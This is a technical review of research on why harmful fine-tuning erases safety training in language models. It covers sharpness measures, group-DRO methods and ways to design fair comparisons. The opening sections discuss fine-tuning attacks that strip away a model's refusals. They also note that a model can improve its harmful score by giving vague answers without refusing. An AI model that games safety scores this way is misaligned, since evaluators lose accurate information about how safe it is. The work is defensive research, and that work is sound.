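Other researchers have chosen safety examples without measuring sharpness. *Pharmacist* (2025) trains a selector to rank safety examples by quality and importance for safety, then keeps only a core subset, aiming for better protection with less data. This cuts training time by more than half. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) mixes a few safety examples into the customer's data and finds that examples with clear refusals and a wide range of topics work best. These findings are a reason to check whether VAA's vulnerable group differs from the rest in topic or in the form of its answers. Chen and colleagues say that vulnerable examples are often underrepresented in the safety data but give no breakdown by topic. If most of the group came from a few rare topics, a developer could protect it by collecting more examples of them.

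The evaluation also stays close to the training data, because the safety examples, the harmful examples in the customer's data, the test requests and the moderation model all derive from BeaverTails, a public collection of dangerous questions with labelled answers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of such defences, notes that experiments have focused on this kind of harmful data and that researchers have not systematically tested attacks that use other data. The harmful score counts only harmful content, so a model can improve its score by giving vague or harmless answers without ever refusing a request.

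A determined attacker would also train harder than the customers in these experiments. At the standard setting, the uploaded data contained only about 100 harmful examples, and the learning rate was less than a third of the one used for safety training. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (ICLR 2026) argues that existing defences remain vulnerable to higher learning rates or larger harmful datasets because the model can still learn from harmful data. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) left several newer defences out of its comparisons, partly because their developers had released no models to test. It adds that the papers proposing these defences all show that harmful fine-tuning can defeat them. Consistent with this, VAA's own scores on SST-2 roughly doubled, from 12.35 to 25.30, as the harmful share of the data rose from zero to 20 percent.

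## Why one data group can look sharper without being less robust

Chen and colleagues compared two groups of safety examples in one model and reported a sharper landscape for the group that fine-tuning erases. Researchers who study sharpness and test error usually compare many models on one set of examples. Andriushchenko and colleagues rule out comparisons between different sets of examples because each set has its own loss surface, but comparing groups requires exactly that. Both groups share the same weights, but they may differ in starting loss, number of examples, perturbation direction and the scale of the weights they depend on. Any of these differences can make one group look sharper. Small constructed cases where the true robustness is known give an idea of how large the distortions can be.

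### Starting loss

Suppose a model can give only two answers to a request, a refusal or a harmful answer. The margin $z$ is the logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of the harmful answer. The model prefers to refuse while $z$ is positive, and its preferred answer changes when $z$ crosses zero. The loss on the refusal is the logistic loss:

$$\ell(z)=\log\left(1+e^{-z}\right)$$

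Suppose also that the margin is a linear function of the weights with a gradient of length $g$, and that all examples in a group have the same margin and gradient. A weight change of length $\rho$ can then lower the margin by at most $\rho g$, so

$$S_{\max}=\ell(z-\rho g)-\ell(z)$$

*Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2022) shows that, for a linear classifier, the smallest weight change that alters the answer has length $z/g$, where $g$ is the length of the input.

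Group A has a margin of 6, group B has a margin of 2, and both have a gradient of length 10. A weight change of length 0.1 can lower either margin by 1. This raises the loss by about 0.004 on A and 0.186 on B, so B looks 44 times as sharp. But B is less robust only by a factor of three, because changing its answer takes a weight change of length 0.2, compared with 0.6 for A.

The exaggeration occurs because the logistic loss flattens at large margins. The loss is about 48 times steeper at a margin of 2 than at a margin of 6. Its second derivative is about 43 times larger, so small random perturbations exaggerate the difference almost as much.

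Loss rises can also put groups in the wrong order. Group C has a margin of 8 and a gradient of length 60.

| Group | Margin | Gradient length | Distance to a changed answer | Loss rise at radius 0.05 | Loss rise at radius 0.1 | Loss rise at radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.074 | 0.186 | 0.566 |
| C | 8 | 60 | 0.133 | 0.006 | 0.127 | 4.018 |

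C is the closest of the three to changing its answer, yet it looks flatter than B at a radius of 0.1 and more than ten times flatter at 0.05. C becomes sharper than B only at a radius of about 0.11.

These figures already subtract the starting loss. This is necessary because, as Zhuang and colleagues show, a sharp minimum with a low loss and a flat minimum with a higher loss can have the same loss at the perturbed weights. After subtraction, A and B still differ by a factor of 44. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* also divides the rise by one plus the starting loss, in a definition adapted from Keskar and colleagues, but this would only reduce the factor to 39. Dividing by the starting loss itself overcorrects. The relative rise is then 171 percent for A, 147 percent for B and about 37,700 percent for C, which makes A look less robust than B. At large margins, the relative rise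 is close to $e^{\rho g}-1$, which depends on how fast the margin falls but not on how large it was to begin with.

Requests that the model already answers harmfully can look the sharpest. With a margin of $-6$ and a gradient of length 10, the worst weight change of length 0.1 raises the loss by about 1.0, even though the model was already failing to refuse. If 5 percent of group A were such requests, with gradients in the same direction as the rest, the group's measured sharpness would rise from 0.004 to 0.054.

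The same effect occurs when a model chooses among thousands of tokens. For a vector $p$ of token probabilities, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the logits (the scores the model converts into probabilities) is $\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$. It approaches zero as the model puts all its probability on one token. In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) point out that this happens whether the token is right or wrong, so overconfidence is a spurious way to reduce sharpness. They split the gradient of SAM's sharpness penalty into one part that works through the logits and another that changes the geometry of the function. In language models trained on web text, the logit part was far larger after the first few steps, while in image classifiers the two parts were comparable for most of training.

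Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, made a related argument about image classifiers. Solutions with low loss and large weights should look flat by Hessian measures, so penalizing large weights should make a network look sharper even when it improves performance on new data. Granziol found this pattern in models ranging from logistic regression to wide residual networks.

### Group size

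Just as worst-case sharpness tends to be higher for smaller batches, it tends to be higher for smaller groups, even when the examples are of the same kind. To see why, split a group $G$ into $k$ equal parts $G_1,\dots,G_k$. The loss on the whole group is the mean of the losses on the parts, so for any weight change $\delta$ within the radius,

$$L_G(w+\delta)-L_G(w)=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left[L_{G_j}(w+\delta)-L_{G_j}(w)\right]\le\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}S_{\max}(G_j)$$

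The inequality holds because no permitted change can raise the loss on a part by more than that part's own worst case. Since this is true of every $\delta$, it is true of the worst one for the whole group:

$$S_{\max}(G)\le\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}S_{\max}(G_j)$$

The two sides are equal only if a single weight change is the worst for every part at once. (Zhuang and colleagues write an equals sign for parts of one example each, but in general only the inequality holds.)

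Suppose each example has a gradient of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. The gradient of the average loss over $N$ examples then has length $1/\sqrt N$, and a small step of length $\rho$ along this gradient raises the loss by about $\rho/\sqrt N$. The increase is $0.1\rho$ for 100 examples and $0.025\rho$ for 1,600, so the smaller group looks four times as sharp. The effect of group size can be greater at a minimum of the loss. If each example contributes equal curvature along its own perpendicular direction, the top eigenvalue of the Hessian is proportional to $1/N$, and the smaller group looks 16 times as sharp.

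Real examples usually have something in common, so their gradients partly align. If every pair of unit gradients in a group of $N$ examples has cosine $c$, the group's average gradient has length $\sqrt{c+(1-c)/N}$. With $c=0.01$, a group of 100 looks 1.37 times as sharp as a group of 1,600, and with $c=0.1$ only 1.04 times. The bias may therefore be small for safety examples, which all train the model to refuse, but confirming this would require measuring the cosines. In the data of Chen and colleagues, the vulnerable group was the smaller one, so any such bias would have made it look sharper.

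Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, prove a more general result for random batches of $m$ examples:

$$\|\nabla L\|\le\mathbb{E}\|\nabla L_B\|\le\sqrt{\|\nabla L\|^2+\frac{\operatorname{tr}(V)}{m}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the full set, $L_B$ is the loss on the batch, and $V$ is the covariance matrix of the single-example gradients. The trace of $V$ is large when the examples' gradients point in different directions. If the gradients follow a log-concave distribution, such as a Gaussian, the expected length grows steadily as the batch shrinks.

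The usual remedy is m-sharpness, which averages sharpness over batches of a fixed size $m$, as Andriushchenko and colleagues did. With $m=100$, the 1,600 examples form 16 batches, and both groups in the perpendicular case have the same m-sharpness, $0.1\rho$. Published values of $m$ are not always comparable, because *Improved Deep Neural Network Generalization Using m-Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) uses $m$ for the number of parts instead of their size.

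Even when both groups use the same batch size $m$, the choice of $m$ can decide which group looks sharper. The expected squared length of a batch gradient is $\|\nabla L\|^2+\operatorname{tr}(V)/m$, where $V$ is the covariance of the per-example gradients. Suppose the first group has $\|\nabla L\|^2=1$ and $\operatorname{tr}(V)=100$, and the second has $\|\nabla L\|^2=4$ and $\operatorname{tr}(V)=10$. At $m=8$, the expected squared length is 13.5 for the first group and 5.25 for the second. At $m=1024$, it is 1.1 for the first and 4.0 for the second. The order reverses because a larger batch reduces the contribution from variation among examples, leaving mainly the gradient they share.

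Many researchers use small batches because they work better in training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained image classifiers with several kinds of weight perturbation. Worst-case perturbations computed on 128 examples clearly reduced test error, while random perturbations and worst-case perturbations computed on the whole training set helped little. This result is a reason to use small batches in SAM, but it does not establish which batch size best predicts forgetting.

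An inaccurate search can add to the size bias. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the sharpness found by one gradient step with the sharpness found by 100 steps. The single step tended to fall further short on larger batches, and with 1,024 examples it could miss 90 percent of the rise in loss that the 100-step search found.

Random perturbations have no size bias. The expected loss rise is an average over both weight changes and examples, and one can take the two averages in either order:

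$$S_{\text{avg}}(G)=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}S_{\text{avg}}(G_j)$$

A random sample of 100 examples therefore has the same expected average-case sharpness as the 1,600 they came from, although the estimate is noisier.

### Separate or shared directions

Worst-case sharpness is measured separately for each group, using the weight change that raises that group's loss the most. The two results therefore come from two different altered models, and the two losses may not occur together in either model. The results show how vulnerable each group is to its own worst change. Finding out which group a given change would damage more requires testing both groups on the same altered model.

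One data group can look sharper than another and still be damaged less by fine-tuning. Suppose group P has a gradient of length 10 and group Q has one of length 8. Moving the weights a distance of 0.1 in each group's own worst direction raises P's loss by about 1.0 and Q's by about 0.8, so P looks slightly sharper. Now suppose fine-tuning moves the weights the same distance in a direction whose cosine is 0.1 with P's gradient and 0.5 with Q's. P's loss rises by about 0.1 and Q's by about 0.4, which is four times as much.

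Choosing the worst direction for the pooled data reverses the size bias and can make the larger group look sharper. The pooled gradient weights each group by its number of examples. If a group of 1,600 and a group of 100 have perpendicular gradients of equal length, a step along the pooled gradient raises the loss on the larger group 16 times as much as on the smaller one. Averaging the two group gradients with equal weight avoids this bias.

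The most relevant shared direction for predicting what fine-tuning will erase is $w'-w$, the change in weights from an actual fine-tuning run. This run should be different from the one used to sort the examples into groups. The sorting run made the vulnerable group's answers harmful, so we would already expect that group's loss to rise more along its direction. With random perturbations, using the same draws for both groups also removes some of the noise from the comparison.

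### Rescaling the weights

Rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness without changing its outputs. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* demonstrates this with rectified linear units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying the input to such a unit by any positive $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha$, so the network computes the same function if the weights leading into a layer of these units are multiplied by $\alpha$ and the weights leading out are divided by $\alpha$.

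The derivatives do change. If $H_{11}$ and $H_{22}$ are the blocks of the Hessian for the incoming and outgoing weights, the rescaled network has

$$H'=\begin{pmatrix}\alpha^{-2}H_{11}&H_{12}\\H_{21}&\alpha^{2}H_{22}\end{pmatrix}$$

Making $\alpha$ very small or very large makes one of these blocks enormous. Rescaling can therefore give any minimum with a nonzero Hessian an arbitrarily large top eigenvalue without changing the network's outputs. In deeper networks, it can enlarge many eigenvalues at once. The argument also works for perturbations of finite size. If we shrink the incoming weights until their norm equals the perturbation radius, a permitted perturbation can set them all to zero, and the output no longer depends on the input.

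Two groups in one model share the same weights, so rescaling might seem to affect them equally. It doesn't if they depend on different weights. Suppose the losses on two groups are

$$L_1=(u_1v_1-1)^2,\qquad L_2=(u_2v_2-1)^2$$

and all four weights equal 1. Both losses are zero. At any point where $uv=1$, the Hessian of $(uv-1)^2$ has one nonzero eigenvalue, $2(u^2+v^2)$, so each group has a top curvature of 4. Setting $u_1=10$ and $v_1=0.1$ leaves the product at 1 and the function unchanged, but raises the first group's top curvature to about 200. At a radius of 0.1, its worst-case loss rise goes from 0.02 to 1.0. Since there is only one nonzero eigenvalue, the trace grows by the same factor of 50, and random noise gives the same false impression.

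Whether the rescaled model is less robust depends on the kind of robustness. It responds to every changed input as before, but fixed-size noise in its weights damages it more, and further training can too. When new data push the product $u_1v_1$ up or down, a small step of ordinary gradient descent changes the product in proportion to $u_1^2+v_1^2$, which is 50 times larger after the rescaling. AdamW's first step is about equally long for every weight, so it changes the product in proportion to $|u_1|+|v_1|$, which is about 5 times larger.

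Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a lopsided pair. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pushes $u^2+v^2$ down, and for a fixed product that sum is smallest when the two weights have equal size. Milder imbalances may affect comparisons between safety examples, but how much is an open question.

Flat directions can also result from the way a network represents its function. Moving along the curve $u_1v_1=1$ never changes the loss, so one eigenvalue is always zero. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) attributes part of the flatness in shallow networks to symmetries of this kind. Even between networks that compute different functions, sharpness need not distinguish those that generalize well from those that don't. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that both sharp and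 flat models could generalize perfectly on synthetic tasks.

### Adaptive sharpness

Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes the size of each perturbation relative to the size of the weight:

$$S_{\max}^{\text{ad}}(w)=\max_{\|\delta/|w|\|\le\rho}L(w+\delta)-L(w)$$

Each change $\delta_i$ is divided by the magnitude of its own weight, so the limit applies to the list of proportional changes $\delta_i/|w_i|$. The average-case version adds noise with standard deviation $\rho|w_i|$ to weight $i$.

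Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that rescaling the weights does not change this measure if it leaves the model's function unchanged. If the rescaling multiplies weight $i$ by $c_i$, the permitted change $\delta_i$ is also multiplied by $c_i$, so the perturbed weight becomes $c_i(w_i+\delta_i)$. Every perturbed version of the rescaled model therefore computes the same function as a perturbed version of the original, and the largest loss is the same. In the example, the adaptive version of the top curvature stays at 4 after the rescaling.

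The correction has drawbacks. An adaptive perturbation never moves a weight of exactly zero, although further training can. Adaptive sharpness also does not show that the rescaled group is more sensitive to noise of a fixed size. It suits relative errors, such as rounding errors in a number format whose precision scales with each weight.

Average and worst-case sharpness can still rank two data groups differently. Andriushchenko and colleagues study a simple network whose coefficients $\beta_i=u_iv_i$ are products of two weights. Under their assumptions about the data, average adaptive sharpness at a minimum is proportional to $\sum_i\beta_i^2$ and worst-case adaptive sharpness to $\max_i\beta_i^2$. If one group depends on coefficients of 3, 0 and 0, and another on coefficients of 2, 2 and 2, the sums of squares are 9 and 12, but the largest squares are 9 and 4. The second group would therefore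 look sharper under random noise but flatter under a worst-case search.

### Logit normalization

Adaptive sharpness does not correct for overconfidence. Once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying its final weights by a large number pushes both the loss and the adaptive sharpness toward zero without changing any decision. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also compute sharpness after dividing the $K$ logits $f_1,\dots,f_K$ by their standard deviation:

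$$\tilde f_k=\frac{f_k}{\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}(f_j-\bar f)^2}}$$

where $\bar f$ is the mean logit. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant no longer has any effect. Normalization can make models with different training losses easier to compare, and the same reasoning applies to groups.

Normalization works well when there are only two possible answers. The normalized margin is 2 when the model is more likely to refuse and $-2$ when it is more likely to give the harmful answer, whatever the original margin was. The normalized loss on groups A, B and C therefore stays constant until the answer changes, then jumps by 2. As the radius grows, the loss jumps first on C, then on B, then on A, which is the correct order.

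With many tokens, the result also depends on the logits of irrelevant tokens. Suppose there are 1,000 tokens, and the one that begins a refusal has a logit of 10 while the one that begins a harmful answer has a logit of 8. If all the other logits are zero, the normalized gap is 4.9. If the others have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3, the gap is 0.66. The most likely token is the same with or without normalization, but a difference in normalized sharpness may come from tokens the model would almost never choose.

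### Symmetries in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have more symmetries than simple rescaling. In an attention layer, the scores that determine how tokens influence one another depend on two weight matrices only through their product $GH^{\top}$. For any invertible matrix $A$, one can replace $G$ with $GA^{-1}$ and $H$ with $HA^{\top}$ without changing that product. The matrices that carry the content of the tokens have the same freedom. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, calculate that these symmetries make half the weights of a simple attention layer redundant. (Llama and Qwen models rotate the first pair of matrices' outputs according to token position, which rules out most of these replacements for that pair but not for the other.)

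Adaptive sharpness corrects only for the rescaling of individual weights, so other symmetries can still change it. Let $g$ and $h$ be vectors with two entries each, and let the loss be $(g\cdot h-1)^2$. If both vectors are $(1,0)$, the top curvature is 4 by both the ordinary and adaptive measures. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives $(0.71,0.71)$ and leaves their product unchanged. The ordinary curvature is still 4, but the adaptive curvature drops to 2, so here the correction introduces a distortion that the ordinary measure does not have. With $d$ entries per vector, a rotation can reduce the adaptive curvature by a factor of up to $d$.

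Da Silva and colleagues propose geodesic sharpness, which treats all weight settings related by a symmetry as a single point. The perturbations follow geodesics, the equivalent of straight lines in the resulting curved space. A first-order approximation of these paths gives adaptive sharpness.

Da Silva and colleagues tested whether the new measure ranks fine-tuned models by their generalization gap, the difference between test and training error. For 35 BERT language models, the rank correlation was 0.06 with adaptive sharpness and 0.28 or 0.38 with the new measure, depending on how they measured distance. For 72 image classifiers, it strengthened from $-0.41$ to about $-0.7$, so sharper classifiers tended to have smaller gaps. They acknowledge that they cannot yet explain why the sign differs between the two sets of models, and that this limits the measure's use for prediction. Wang and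 Wang (2026), in *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, describe a space of transformers in which models that differ only by symmetries of the attention heads count as one. Neither paper compares data groups within a model, so it is unclear how much a full correction for symmetry would affect such comparisons.

### Designing a fair comparison

A fair test would use equal numbers of examples from each group, the same batch size and the same search procedure. If one group is much larger, the researcher can draw several random samples from it and average the results. Reporting both ordinary and adaptive sharpness would show whether the conclusion depends on the scale of the weights.

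The next step is to pair each vulnerable example with an invulnerable one that has nearly the same starting loss and a safe answer of similar length. If the sharpness gap disappears after this matching, the starting loss may predict forgetting as well as sharpness does, and measuring it takes only one evaluation. But a low margin can be a real cause of fragility, as it is for group B, and matching removes that cause from the comparison. Matching may also select unusual members of each group. The unmatched result therefore belongs in the report too.

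The radii should run from very small values to the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights. In the constructed case, testing only at 0.05 would have made group C look safe. But testing more radii does not guarantee a correct ranking. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the sharpness of four kinds of image classifier at a range of radii, and at no radius did the ranking by sharpness match the ranking by test error. A classifier trained with SAM on large batches was flatter than one trained without SAM on small batches, yet it made more errors on CIFAR-10, 6.80 percent against 6.17.

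Refusal robustness concerns behaviour, so the test also needs to collect answers from the perturbed models. For each request that the original model refused, one can record the smallest radius at which at least half of the random perturbations produce a harmful answer. This radius is the closest practical equivalent to the distances 0.6, 0.2 and 0.133 in the table, although random noise usually has to be much larger than the worst-case change to have the same effect. Nonsensical answers from badly damaged models need to be counted separately, because they would probably lower the harmful score.

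Finally, researchers need to repeat the procedure on models safety-trained with different random seeds. Within each model, shuffling the group labels inside the matched pairs shows how large a gap arises by chance. For random perturbations, this takes no new computation if the loss on every example has been saved. A worst-case search must be rerun after each shuffle, but 19 shuffles are enough for a basic test, because if the labels made no difference, the real gap would exceed all 19 shuffled gaps only about one time in 20.

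## Rare groups in image and text classifiers

VAA takes an idea that researchers had already tried on classifiers and applies it to a language model. A classifier can have high average accuracy and still fail on a rare group of inputs. In Waterbirds, a standard test, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a classifier can score well by relying on the background while misclassifying landbirds on water. Researchers usually measure such failures with worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. Group DRO raises it by giving the most weight in training to the group with the highest loss. Researchers have also claimed that rare groups sit in sharper parts of the loss landscape, and that flattening those parts helps these groups more than reweighting alone.

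### Text classifiers

Kim, Lim and Song (2022), in *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift*, proposed adaptive sharpness-aware group DRO (ASGDRO) and tested it on two text datasets. The task in CivilComments is to predict whether an online comment is toxic, and the groups depend on the label and the identities the comment mentions. In MultiNLI, the task is to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the groups depend on the label and whether negation is present.

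ASGDRO computes one perturbation from the average loss $L$ over all the data, then trains on the group with the highest loss at the perturbed weights:

$$\min_w\max_g L_g(w+\hat\delta),\qquad \hat\delta=\rho\,\frac{T^2\nabla L(w)}{\|T\nabla L(w)\|}$$

The operator $T$ scales each weight's change to the size of that weight, as in adaptive sharpness. The closest method that doesn't use groups is adaptive SAM, which uses the same perturbation but trains on the average loss.

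| Training | Worst-group accuracy, CivilComments (%) | Worst-group accuracy, MultiNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.0 | 67.9 |
| Adaptive SAM | 61.6 | 68.6 |
| Group DRO | 70.0 | 77.7 |
| ASGDRO | 71.4 | 79.0 |

Group DRO accounts for 14.0 of the 15.4 points gained on CivilComments and 9.8 of the 11.1 gained on MultiNLI, and the perturbation adds the remaining 1.4 and 1.3 points. Kim and colleagues took the group DRO figures from earlier papers and give no spread for their own text results. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists the same two group DRO scores with spreads of 2.0 and 1.4 points, so the gains from the perturbation could be noise.

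Methods with no sharpness term do about as well. In the same comparison, LISA, which blends training examples, scored 72.6 on CivilComments. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports that a class-balanced loss raised worst-group accuracy on that dataset from 63.7 to 73.3. In tests in *UNMASK* (2026), that paper's own method, which regularizes the model's internal representations, raised BERT's score on MultiNLI from 62.1 to 73.9. The worst group in those tests had 87 examples, so one answer changed the group's accuracy by more than a percentage point.

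The evidence from a large language model also concerns reweighting. *STaR-DRO* (2026) changes only how group DRO weights the groups. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, this change reduced the average group's validation loss by 34.4 percent compared with standard group DRO.

### Sharpness and image corruption

The perturbation appears to matter more in some image experiments. In *Robust Generalization against Photon-Limited Corruptions via Worst-Case Sharpness Minimization*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) corrupted training images with noise or heavy compression at severities from 0 (clean) to 5. About 37 percent of the images were clean and only 0.3 percent had severity 5. They estimated the worst-case sharpness of each severity level with a single gradient step and found that it increased with severity. But the most corrupted images were also the hardest and the rarest, so a higher starting loss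 or the bias toward small groups could have produced the same trend.

Their method, SharpDRO, adds this sharpness to the loss of the worst-performing distribution $Q$:

$$\min_w\ L_Q(w)+\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}L_Q(w+\delta)-L_Q(w)\Big]$$

On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, it did much better on the rarest group than either of the methods it combines:

| Training | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Accuracy at severity 5 (%) |
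|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.9 | 78.8 |
| SAM | 93.2 | 75.4 |
| Group DRO | 90.2 | 78.2 |
| SharpDRO | 92.9 | 84.7 |

SAM alone lowered accuracy on the rare group and group DRO alone did not improve it, but combining them raised it 6.5 points above group DRO alone. The paper reports standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.04. If these are percentages, they equal one to four images out of 10,000, which is implausibly little variation for separately trained networks. If they are fractions, they equal 1 to 4 points, which is still less than the gain.

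### The loss that cancels

Holland and Hamada (2024), in *Making Robust Generalizers Less Rigid with Loss Concentration*, point out that $L_Q(w)$ appears in SharpDRO's objective once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. It cancels, leaving

$$\min_w\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}L_Q(w+\delta)$$

This is SAM's objective applied to the worst group. The perturbed loss is the sum of the ordinary loss and the sharpness, so a lower objective no longer implies a flatter landscape. For example, if training lowers a group's ordinary loss from 0.5 to 0.2 while its sharpness rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the perturbed loss falls from 0.9 to 0.7. ASGDRO has the same property because it also minimizes only the perturbed loss.

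Holland and Hamada also found that the released SharpDRO code differs from the method in the paper. With $\eta$ as the step size and $p_g$ as the weight on group $g$, its update is

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\Big[\nabla L(w)+\sum_g p_g\nabla L_g(w+\hat\delta)\Big],\qquad \hat\delta=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|}$$

SharpDRO's code perturbs the weights along the gradient of the average loss, as SAM does, rather than the gradient of the worst group's loss. Huang and colleagues suggest that SAM fails on rare groups because common groups dominate its sharpness estimate. If their results came from this code, that explanation is doubtful, because SharpDRO succeeded with the same perturbation direction as SAM.

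The update also includes the ordinary gradient $\nabla L(w)$, which group DRO lacks, so some of the 6.5 points may come from training on the average loss as well as the worst group. Running the code with $\rho=0$ would separate this effect from that of the perturbation. Huang and colleagues varied $\rho$ between 0.01 and 2. Larger values improved accuracy on severely corrupted images but reduced it on mildly corrupted ones, which suggests that the perturbation contributes something.

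The benefit also depends on the size of the network. Holland and Hamada repeated the experiment ten times with a small convolutional network in place of the original wide residual network, and SharpDRO's accuracy, averaged equally over the severity levels, fell substantially. They argue that a large network can fit even the hardest images, whereas a small one has to give up accuracy on other images to do better on the hardest ones. Their alternative emphasizes high losses and penalizes losses that are far from a fixed threshold, without using severity labels or perturbing the weights. It did better than SharpDRO in the small network but worse in the large one.

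### One perturbation or one for each group

Kim and colleagues chose a shared perturbation. They argue that large differences in loss between groups make separate sharpness estimates unreliable, which distorts the weights that group DRO assigns. The shared perturbation is meant to find a region that is flat for all groups at once. But common groups contribute more to the pooled gradient, so the perturbation may have little effect on a rare group's loss.

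Separate perturbations avoid this, but each one needs enough examples of its group in the batch. With 100 images per batch, about three-quarters of batches would contain no image at SharpDRO's highest severity.

Ji, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Distributional Robustness with Group-Wise Flat Minima*, use separate perturbations in their method, G2-SAM. At each step it selects the quarter of the groups with the highest loss, $W$, and minimizes

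$$\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{g\in W}\Big[L_g(w)+\lambda\big(L_g(w+\hat\delta_g)-L_g(w)\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat\delta_g$ is a SAM step along the gradient of group $g$. The term in brackets is VAA's group objective with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.1, so the original loss does not cancel but keeps a weight of 0.9. Their comparison covers image data only:

| Training | Worst-group accuracy, coloured digits (%) | Waterbirds (%) | FairFace (%) |
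|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.8 | 77.1 | 93.0 |
| SAM | 38.0 | 78.5 | 93.2 |
| Group DRO | 78.4 | 91.4 | 91.0 |
| G2-SAM | 86.4 | 91.9 | 93.6 |

In the coloured-digit task, a digit's colour matches its class in 99 percent of the training images, and the rare groups are the digits whose colour does not match. G2-SAM's gain of 8 points over group DRO is much larger than the spread between runs, which was 1.6 points for group DRO and 1.0 for G2-SAM.

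The Waterbirds result is much weaker. G2-SAM's score includes the effect of a second stage that retrains the last layer on balanced data. When Ji and colleagues added the same stage to plain SAM, it reached 92.8, slightly better than G2-SAM's 91.9. (They report 91.9 in two tables but 92.9 in the text.) With the last layer retrained in both cases, flattening the landscape without regard to groups worked at least as well as flattening it for the worst group.

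Ji and colleagues divide FairFace, a set of face photographs, into 14 groups by race and gender. Removing the sharpness term lowered G2-SAM's worst-group accuracy from 93.6% to 90.6%, which they regard as proof that the term drives the improvement. But ordinary training reached 93.0%, so training only on the worst groups had done harm, and most of the sharpness term's 3-point gain came from undoing it. Applying the term to randomly chosen groups gave 92.5%, so targeting the worst groups added about one point.

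Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Long-Tailed Learning via Loss Landscape Geometry*, also use separate perturbations, but remove the direction that the groups share. Their data are long-tailed, meaning that a few classes have many images and most have few. The method clusters the classes into groups, computes the gradient of each group, and subtracts the part that lies along the average gradient:

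$$\hat g_g=\nabla L_g-\frac{\nabla L_g^{\top}\nabla L}{\|\nabla L\|^2}\,\nabla L$$

A small step along $\hat g_g$ raises the loss on group $g$ but, to first order, leaves the average loss unchanged. The perturbation therefore tests what is specific to the group. Smaller groups also get a larger perturbation radius. ASGDRO, by contrast, perturbs only along the average gradient.

On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, the method reached 53.2 percent overall accuracy, compared with 52.1 percent when plain SAM replaced the new perturbation. Classes with fewer than 20 training images gained only 0.4 points, from 34.5 to 34.9, while those with 20 to 100 gained 1.9. Using only the part of each group's gradient that lies along the average gradient gave 46.4 percent overall, and Chen, Liu and colleagues conclude that this direction is harmful. However, SAM as they define it also perturbs along the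 average gradient, so the low score probably has another cause, such as the size of the steps. They did not compare their method with group DRO.

In *FairSAM*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) return to a shared perturbation but reweight the examples so that each demographic group counts equally. They trained on clean photographs and tested on corrupted ones. When the task was to recognize blond hair, noise reduced accuracy more for one gender than the other. For the disadvantaged gender, accuracy under noise was 82.4 percent after ordinary training, 83.0 with reweighting alone, 87.9 with SAM, and 91.4 with FairSAM. A variant that perturbed the weights only for the disadvantaged group scored 89.4. Unlike in the text results, reweighting alone barely improved accuracy, and the perturbation improved it substantially.

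FairSAM's main measure of fairness, the difference between groups in points of accuracy lost to corruption, is less informative because a method can narrow that difference by making the advantaged group lose more. In a second task, judging nose size in pictures with artificial snow, the difference shrank from 5.8 points with SAM to 1.0 with FairSAM. About two thirds of that reduction came from the advantaged group, whose loss of accuracy grew from 0.9 to 4.0 points. Dai and colleagues don't report sharpness for each group or a comparison with group DRO.

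### Is sharpness the cause?

If sharpness made rare groups weak, methods that help them should do so by flattening their part of the landscape. Kim and colleagues measured the largest Hessian eigenvalue for the common and rare groups in Waterbirds, which makes a rough check possible:

| Training | Largest eigenvalue, common groups | Largest eigenvalue, rare groups | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
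| Ordinary | 990 | 4,894 | 63.7 |
| Adaptive SAM | 972 | 5,475 | 72.4 |
| Group DRO | 131 | 447 | 90.6 |
| ASGDRO | 107 | 342 | 91.0 |

After ordinary training, the rare groups are about five times as sharp. Group DRO reduces their curvature by 91 percent, even though it has no sharpness term. Adding the perturbation lowers the eigenvalue by another quarter but raises accuracy by only 0.4 points. Adaptive SAM improves accuracy by almost 9 points over ordinary training, while the rare groups become slightly sharper. The accuracy for ordinary training comes from an earlier paper, so the two accuracies may not be fully comparable.

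These figures fit better with sharpness as a symptom. A poorly learned group can look sharp just because its loss is high, and its curvature drops once reweighting makes the model learn it, even though nothing was done to reduce curvature directly. A rare group may also look sharp simply because it has few examples. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) finds that larger datasets reshape the landscape, so that solutions that were sharp on little data become relatively flat.

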